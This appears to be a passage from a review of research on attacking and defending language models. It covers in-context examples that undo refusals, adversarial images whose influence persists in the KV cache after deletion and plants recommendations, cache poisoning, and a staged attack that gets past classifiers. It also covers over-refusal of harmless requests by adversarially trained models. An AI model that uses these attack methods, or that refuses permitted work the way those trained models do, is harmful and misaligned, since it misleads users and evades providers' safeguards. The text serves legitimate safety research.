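Outside work also provides some confirmation that the original recipe works on newer models. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) applied it to small models from 2025, in English and Turkish. An attacker trained only to imitate known harmful prompts succeeded 8% of the time, and adding the two GFlowNet stages raised this to 79%. The English prompts worked nearly as well on a larger model from the same family, but the Turkish prompts were much less effective there. Ozcam and colleagues attribute this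 to the Turkish prompts being less varied.

Each improved attacker got past the defence built from its predecessor's prompts, so the safety of a model tuned on collected prompts is limited by how broad the collection is. One alternative is adversarial training, which needs no fixed collection.

### Undoing refusals with examples

Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training. This is called in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Can Re-learn Forbidden Tasks* (2024), a preprint of a paper presented at an ICML workshop that year, Sophie Xhonneux, Dobre and others investigated whether an attacker could use it to bring back behaviour that training had forbidden. They began with harmless cases, such as a model trained to refuse to summarise invented news articles, and then moved on to safety tuning.

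Examples of compliance in the prompt were enough to undo refusals in Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B, two open-weight chat models. This resembles the recovery of "unlearned" facts, because training had suppressed a behaviour the models could still produce. The same basic attack failed on Llama2-7B, which shows that safety tuning can withstand it. That doesn't show the tuning is robust, since the embedding-space attack succeeded on every request tried against the same model.

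### What a cache keeps after the image has gone

In all the attacks so far, the harmful input is in the model's context when it takes effect. In their 2026 paper, Dobre and colleagues show that an attack can still work after an operator deletes the input, because of the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that language models keep so they can run faster.

At each layer of the network, every token has a key and a value, two vectors computed from the model's current representation of that token. A new token compares its own query vector with the keys of all the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of their values:

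softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of the vectors. Earlier tokens never look ahead, so their keys and values stay the same as the text grows, and the model can store them instead of recomputing them.

But after the first layer, a token's representation includes information from earlier tokens. If a conversation opens with an image, the keys and values of the model's reply depend partly on that image. Deleting the image's entries from the cache doesn't change the reply's entries, which still differ from those the same words would have if the model had read them without the image.

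Systems keep this leftover cached memory because it is useful. An agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) eventually runs out of room in its context and has to compact it, usually by replacing the conversation with a summary. Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026), in *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the cache through compaction and ran experiments up to 11.3 times faster. They also found that the cache carried information forward long after it had left the context.

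The attack builds on one by Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, where the victim is the user. An attacker posts a photograph with changes too small to notice, and the user gives it to a chatbot. The image stays in the context throughout the conversation. The model behaves normally, for more than 25 turns in some tests, until the user asks about a topic the attacker chose. It then makes a planted recommendation: GameStop stock, a particular political party, a particular phone, or a car that doesn't exist.

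Dobre and colleagues used the same four targets but hid the image from the model before the crucial question. The earlier attack's success rate then fell to 0%, so attacks do not by default keep working once their input is hidden. They next optimised images to work after removal and tested them on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that accepts pictures. The new images succeeded roughly 80–90% of the time for the stock and the party, and 40–60% for the car and the phone. The first two targets used photographs of landmarks and the others used everyday scenes, so the gap could come from either the pictures or the targets.

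The effect weakens as the conversation gets longer, and for the phone the success rate fell to about 20% in the longest conversations. Preparing the images on longer conversations helped, and the best version still worked for 85% of images after 100 turns when the researchers made three versions of each attack and kept the strongest. The average success rate over all three was 42%. The attack also worked on Gemma-4-12B, where it succeeded in 73% of conversations after six turns, even though most of that model's layers have access to only the latest 1,024 tokens.

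The compaction results are the most worrying for agents. The model wrote a summary and then had access only to its system prompt, the summary with its original cache, and whatever came later. The attack succeeded in 89% of conversations if the image stayed visible until the summary was finished, and in 70% if it was visible only on the first turn. An attack counted as a failure if the summary mentioned the planted recommendation, so a person or filter reading a successful attack's summary would not have found it there.

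These two percentages are optimistic, again because they use the best of three versions. The paper argues that a real attacker could also prepare several images and choose among them. But here the best version was chosen separately for each conversation length, using the same conversations as the reported results, and an attacker can't know in advance how long a user will chat. Some of the successes would also have looked odd to a user. Counting only conversations in which every ordinary reply was acceptable and both the summary and the final recommendation were coherent, the rates were 64% and 57%.

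### Recomputing the cache

To locate the attack's influence, Dobre and colleagues took conversations in which the attack had worked and had the model reread the same text with the unaltered photograph. With the cache from this second reading, the planted recommendation never appeared. They also did the reverse, building a cache with the altered image over a conversation the model had written with the clean one. This brought the recommendation back in 57% of cases with images optimised to work when hidden just before the crucial question, and in 92% with images optimised to work when hidden straight after the first turn. The swap is convincing evidence that the cache carries the attack, because the words are identical and only the stored numbers differ.

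An operator can therefore remove this attack by discarding the cache and recomputing it from the remaining text. This takes extra computation and may make answers worse. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to condense their own reasoning as they went, and accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when they removed what the cache had kept from the hidden text. Those models had learned to work with such a cache, so other models might lose less accuracy.

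Nobody optimised the images to survive recomputation, and by the standards that Dobre and his co-authors set in 2023, the defence still needs to be tested against images optimised in this way. An attacker would have to make the image's influence carry over through the text of the summary or the replies. That may be possible, but a text filter might then be able to detect it.

Other groups have found related weaknesses in systems that share a cache between users. In *HijackKV* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used optimised text to alter the stored states of harmless passages, which the system then reused for other people. Optimising the text requires the weights of a model. Zhu, Jung and Szyller needed only ordinary queries in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026). They led a model through misleading reasoning to an answer. The system then discarded the reasoning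 but kept the answer's cache. Reusing this cache produced the attacker's chosen result up to 79% of the time on the same question, and 16–46% of the time when the system retrieved it for related questions.

Zhu and colleagues' case isolates the effect of the cache less cleanly than the one with images, because the text the system kept already contained the wrong answer. Even so, the cache built after the misleading reasoning consistently did more damage than a fresh cache of the same text. They suggest checking everything that contributed to a cache before storing it. This is harder with images, since a filter would have to recognise changes that people can't see.

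The practical danger of the image attack is still uncertain. The attacker needs white-box access to optimise the image, and Dobre and colleagues did not test whether their images work on closed models. The immediate risk is to systems that run open-weight models and retain their caches, because an attacker can download the same weights and prepare an image without contacting the target system.

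## Defences trained into the model: continuous adversarial training and red flag tokens

Adversarial training has the best record of any defence for image classifiers, but it requires generating new attacks throughout training. For language models, this takes a great deal of computation, because a single text attack can require running the model thousands of times.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by attacking the embeddings instead of the text. Dobre is not an author, but four of the five authors wrote *Soft Prompt Threats* with him. The training uses the embedding-space attack he helped to develop, and his 2025 paper on defences builds on this paper.

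### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training nests one search inside another. The inner search looks for the change δ to an input x that does the most damage, and the outer search adjusts the model's weights θ to limit that damage:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the right output, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, but someone attacking a chat model usually wants a particular harmful answer, so Xhonneux and colleagues choose the δ that makes that answer, ŷ, as likely as possible. They run ten steps of the embedding-space attack on the request's own tokens, and limit each change to between 5% and 10% of the average size of the model's embeddings.

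Their main method, CAT, then adjusts the weights to lower the sum of three losses:

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y′ | x′)

The toward loss, −log f(y | x + δ), makes a refusal more likely under attack. In these experiments the refusal was always "Sorry, I can't do that." The away loss, log f(ŷ | x + δ), makes the harmful answer less likely. This loss falls without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero, so the researchers added cut-offs to keep training from pushing it too far. The utility loss, −log f(y′ | x′), uses ordinary requests x′ and good replies y′. Without it, a model could do well on the other two losses by refusing everything.

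Their other method, CAPO, does without the ordinary data. It compares the model with a frozen copy f₀ from before the training:

h = log [f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x)] − log [f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x)]

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². The quantity h measures how far training has moved the model from the harmful answer towards the refusal. With β = 0.25, for example, the target is h = 2. The odds of the refusal against the harmful answer, with the attack in place, should then be e² ≈ 7.4 times what they originally were without it. Overshooting the target costs as much as falling short, so the training has a natural stopping point well before the model refuses everything.

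### What it costs and how well it works

Xhonneux and colleagues compare their methods with R2D2, which they regard as the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a range of attacks. R2D2 comes from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks. It trains the model against suffixes generated by GCG, the best-known text attack of 2023. To save time, it keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves eight at each step instead of generating new ones from scratch. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, a version of Zephyr 7B, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat.

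| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the model per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Training iterations | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per batch | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that their training takes at least 299 times less compute than R2D2. That figure is for CAPO, and CAT takes about 700 times less. They may overstate the savings, because they count 2,000 iterations for R2D2, while *HarmBench* describes a run of 500 steps. If the two papers count steps in the same way, CAPO still takes about 75 times less compute than R2D2.

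Training models to resist changes that nobody can type also largely protected them against attacks in ordinary text. PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's replies, succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr trained with CAT and 40% of the time against the R2D2 version. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO withstood every attempt by GCG, PAIR and a third text attack. When the researchers trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attacks, it became no more robust, so the gains came from including attacks in training. But the gains were uneven, and PAIR still succeeded often against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B.

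These percentages come from only 40 HarmBench requests, because the text attacks used for testing are slow. The Zephyr result is therefore 4 successes against 16, and a model with a perfect score on 40 requests could still have a true failure rate of about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using embedding attacks as a proxy for GCG because they take less compute. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they had only four data points.

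### Where adversarial training fails

A model that resists attacks is of little use if it also refuses harmless requests, and the usual benchmarks may not detect this. Researchers normally run safety tests with the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation, but run knowledge tests without it, so a model can refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on knowledge.

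Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the clipped, commanding style of HarmBench to test the models. R2D2 refused far more of them than their own CAT and CAPO models did. It refused a command to tell a story but answered a dangerous request that opened with a polite phrase. The CAT and CAPO models were also sensitive to phrasing, though less so. The models were evidently responding partly to grammar rather than to harm. General benchmark scores also fell somewhat for all the CAT models.

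A later audit tested R2D2 at different points in its training. Early on, the model blocked every attack in a fixed set, but it also refused harmless requests at the highest rate and failed a check of basic usefulness. As it became useful again, attacks started to work again. GCG, adapted to the defended model, succeeded 41.5% of the time at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500. These rates are far above HarmBench's original 5.9%. The set-ups may differ, but Dobre and his co-authors had warned about this sort of discrepancy in 2023.

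CAT has since had a similar setback. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attacked it with prompts from a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text instead of only continuing it. They gave the diffusion model the opening of a harmful answer and had it fill in a request that would naturally come before. This attack, called inpainting, succeeded on 88% of requests against Llama 3 8B trained with CAT.

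They argue that CAT searches thoroughly around each training request but has too few requests to start from. Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses inpainting to generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 most effective, and applies CAT to those. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on both text and embedding attacks, and XSTest consists of harmless requests that can sound dangerous.

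| Training | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Inpainting succeeds | Any of five attacks succeeds | Complies on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Inpainted prompts without CAT | 20% | 13% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT cut the worst-case figure further, to 18%, against 93% for CAT. But DAT's lead comes almost entirely from inpainting, the attack it trained on. On Llama 3, the individual rates imply that the other four attacks together broke CAT on 13–17% of requests and DAT on 8–18%. Hu and colleagues motivate their work with two simple tricks that defeat current defences, putting a request in the past tense and translating it, but their main comparison includes neither.

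They do have evidence that natural prompts matter. A model trained on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour withstood 39% of inpainting attacks, while one trained on the 16 most effective withstood 78%. They also prove that training on the diffusion model's prompts estimates the true average risk to within 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the generated prompts differ from real ones. In practice, nobody knows ε, and attackers do not pick prompts at random from ordinary language.

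DAT and CAT both still make models less helpful. Llama 3 complied with fewer than half of the XSTest requests after training with either method. Qwen's compliance fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with CAT and to 46.4% with DAT.

### A flag instead of a refusal

One problem with these methods is that they replace one answer with a completely different one. In *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens* (2025), equal first authors Xhonneux and Dobre and their colleagues tried a much smaller change. They added a single new token to the model's vocabulary and trained the model to produce it when its answer is harmful or about to become so. The answer itself stays the same. The company running the model watches for the token and decides whether to withhold the reply, so the user never has to see the flag.

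The training again combines three losses:

- The flag loss raises the probability of the red flag token at varying positions within harmful answers. The model therefore learns to flag an answer that turns harmful halfway through, or one whose opening an attacker wrote.
- A further loss covers the text after the flag. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the model's predictions and those of the original model. The flag therefore does not disturb the rest of the answer.
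- The last loss applies the same penalty to harmless conversations, so the model behaves there as it did before and rarely produces the flag.

The provider can monitor the flag's probability instead of waiting for the model to output the flag, because the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Suppose that at some point in a reply the flag has a probability of 0.004 and the most likely token has 0.6. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it would not output the flag there. A provider that blocks any reply in which the flag's probability exceeds 0.001 would still catch this one.

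Lowering the threshold catches more harmful replies but causes more false alarms, particularly in long replies. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, about 5% of harmless 500-token replies would contain a false alarm. The provider can adjust this balance after training, whereas a model trained to refuse has its balance built in.

The flag also makes testing easier, because a program can check for the token instead of using a judge model to classify replies as refusals. This avoids some of the scoring errors described earlier. Someone still has to decide which requests should raise the flag.

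### How the flag holds up

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues tested the red flag token on Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5. They counted a defence as successful if the model refused or produced the token. The models trained to use the token kept nearly all of their general ability.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Pre-filling the start of the answer | Near-perfect defence on all three models |
| Sampling many answers | Near-perfect defence on all three models |
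| Refusal ablation | Failed on Llama, succeeded on Mistral and Phi |
| Embedding-space attack | Drew coherent harmful answers from Mistral; hard to interpret on Llama |

Refusal ablation removes the internal feature that a model uses to decide whether to refuse. On Llama, where the researchers had tuned the defences to similar levels of general ability, CAT did significantly worse than the red flag token against both ablation and pre-filling. The result of the embedding attack on Llama is unclear because the attacked model seldom wrote coherent text.

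The authors concede that the flag is of little use against anyone who has the weights, since they can ignore it. They included the white-box attacks as a worst-case check. They did not try GCG or similar text attacks, saying that these could not break the undefended Llama. This is a more relevant gap, because an attacker who knew about the flag could search for text that keeps the flag's probability low while the harmful answer continues. That task is different from overcoming a refusal and possibly easier.

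Longer conversations did not seem to weaken the flag, even though the model had trained only on single exchanges. The researchers placed 50 harmful requests after ordinary chats of varying lengths and saw no decline in the flag's probability in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens. That is short by current standards, however, and an agent may work through many times that number.

The newer version of the paper replaces "Detection" in the title with "Mitigation". According to its abstract, a model given a few examples in the prompt can learn to stop and reason after raising the flag, then either steer away from the harmful answer or correct a false alarm. Xhonneux and Dobre used the same kind of in-context learning in 2024 to undo refusals. The flag also generalised to languages that a model does not officially support, such as Japanese for Llama 3.

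### Storing the defence separately

Many providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and customers can use this to train away the model's refusals. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues suggest adding the safety training back afterwards. They store it in a LoRA module, a small correction that leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Where a layer multiplies its input by a large matrix W, the corrected layer uses W + BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Because the module is separate from the original weights, the provider can keep it and add it to whatever model the customer's training produces.

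Adding the flag module to Llama 3.2 3B after hostile fine-tuning restored much of the model's ability to flag harmful answers, although catching more of them still meant more false alarms. A stored CAT module also helped, but it has no threshold to adjust, so the provider can only choose how many times to apply it. Combining the two modules worked well. Adding the flag module after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics did not significantly reduce the model's gains from that training.

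This protection depends on the provider keeping control of the finished model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the module out.

### Refusal tokens and classifiers

The closest earlier idea to the red flag token is the refusal token, from 2024. A model trained this way begins each reply with a token that marks it as a refusal or an answer, and the provider can adjust how readily the model refuses. A red flag token instead marks harmful content, and it can appear anywhere in the reply.

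To test whether a movable flag works better, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues compared it with one in a fixed position. The fixed flag did only slightly worse against embedding attacks and equally well against the others. After hostile fine-tuning, it did much worse, and applying its module several times did not help. The evidence for a movable flag therefore comes mainly from one experiment with one small model.

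For most providers, the obvious alternative to a red flag token is an external classifier, a separate model that checks requests or replies. A classifier requires extra computation, whereas the main model already computes the flag's probability with each token. But a provider can replace a classifier without retraining the main model, and an attack that works on the main model does not necessarily work on the classifier. Classifiers also now need to see less of a reply. One that reads replies as the model writes them performed about as well as those that wait for the end, after seeing on average only the first 18% of the tokens.

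Classifiers are a useful layer of defence in 2026, but attackers can defeat them one at a time. In one test, a strong conventional attack never got through a system with classifiers on both requests and replies. A staged attack succeeded 71% of the time by combining text that got past the first classifier with an instruction that made the model repeat text that got past the second. The staged attack was weaker than the conventional one against the model alone. A red flag token would add another defence for such an attacker to defeat, though nobody appears to have tested the combination against a staged attack. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues advise against making the flag the only safeguard in a critical system.

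Other researchers have continued to develop ways for a model to catch harm in its own text. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang et al. (2026) aim to make a model's existing safety training work at any point in a reply. They report average success rates below 3% for several well-known attacks, including GCG and PAIR, with few needless refusals. The protection also survives ordinary instruction tuning afterwards. *Beyond Safe Data* (ICML 2026) inserts short comments on safety into the pretraining text. In models of 1.7 billion parameters, this substantially reduced the success of both fine-tuning attacks and attacks on the finished model. A developer has to use that method when first training the model, but can add a red flag token to an existing model with a single GPU.
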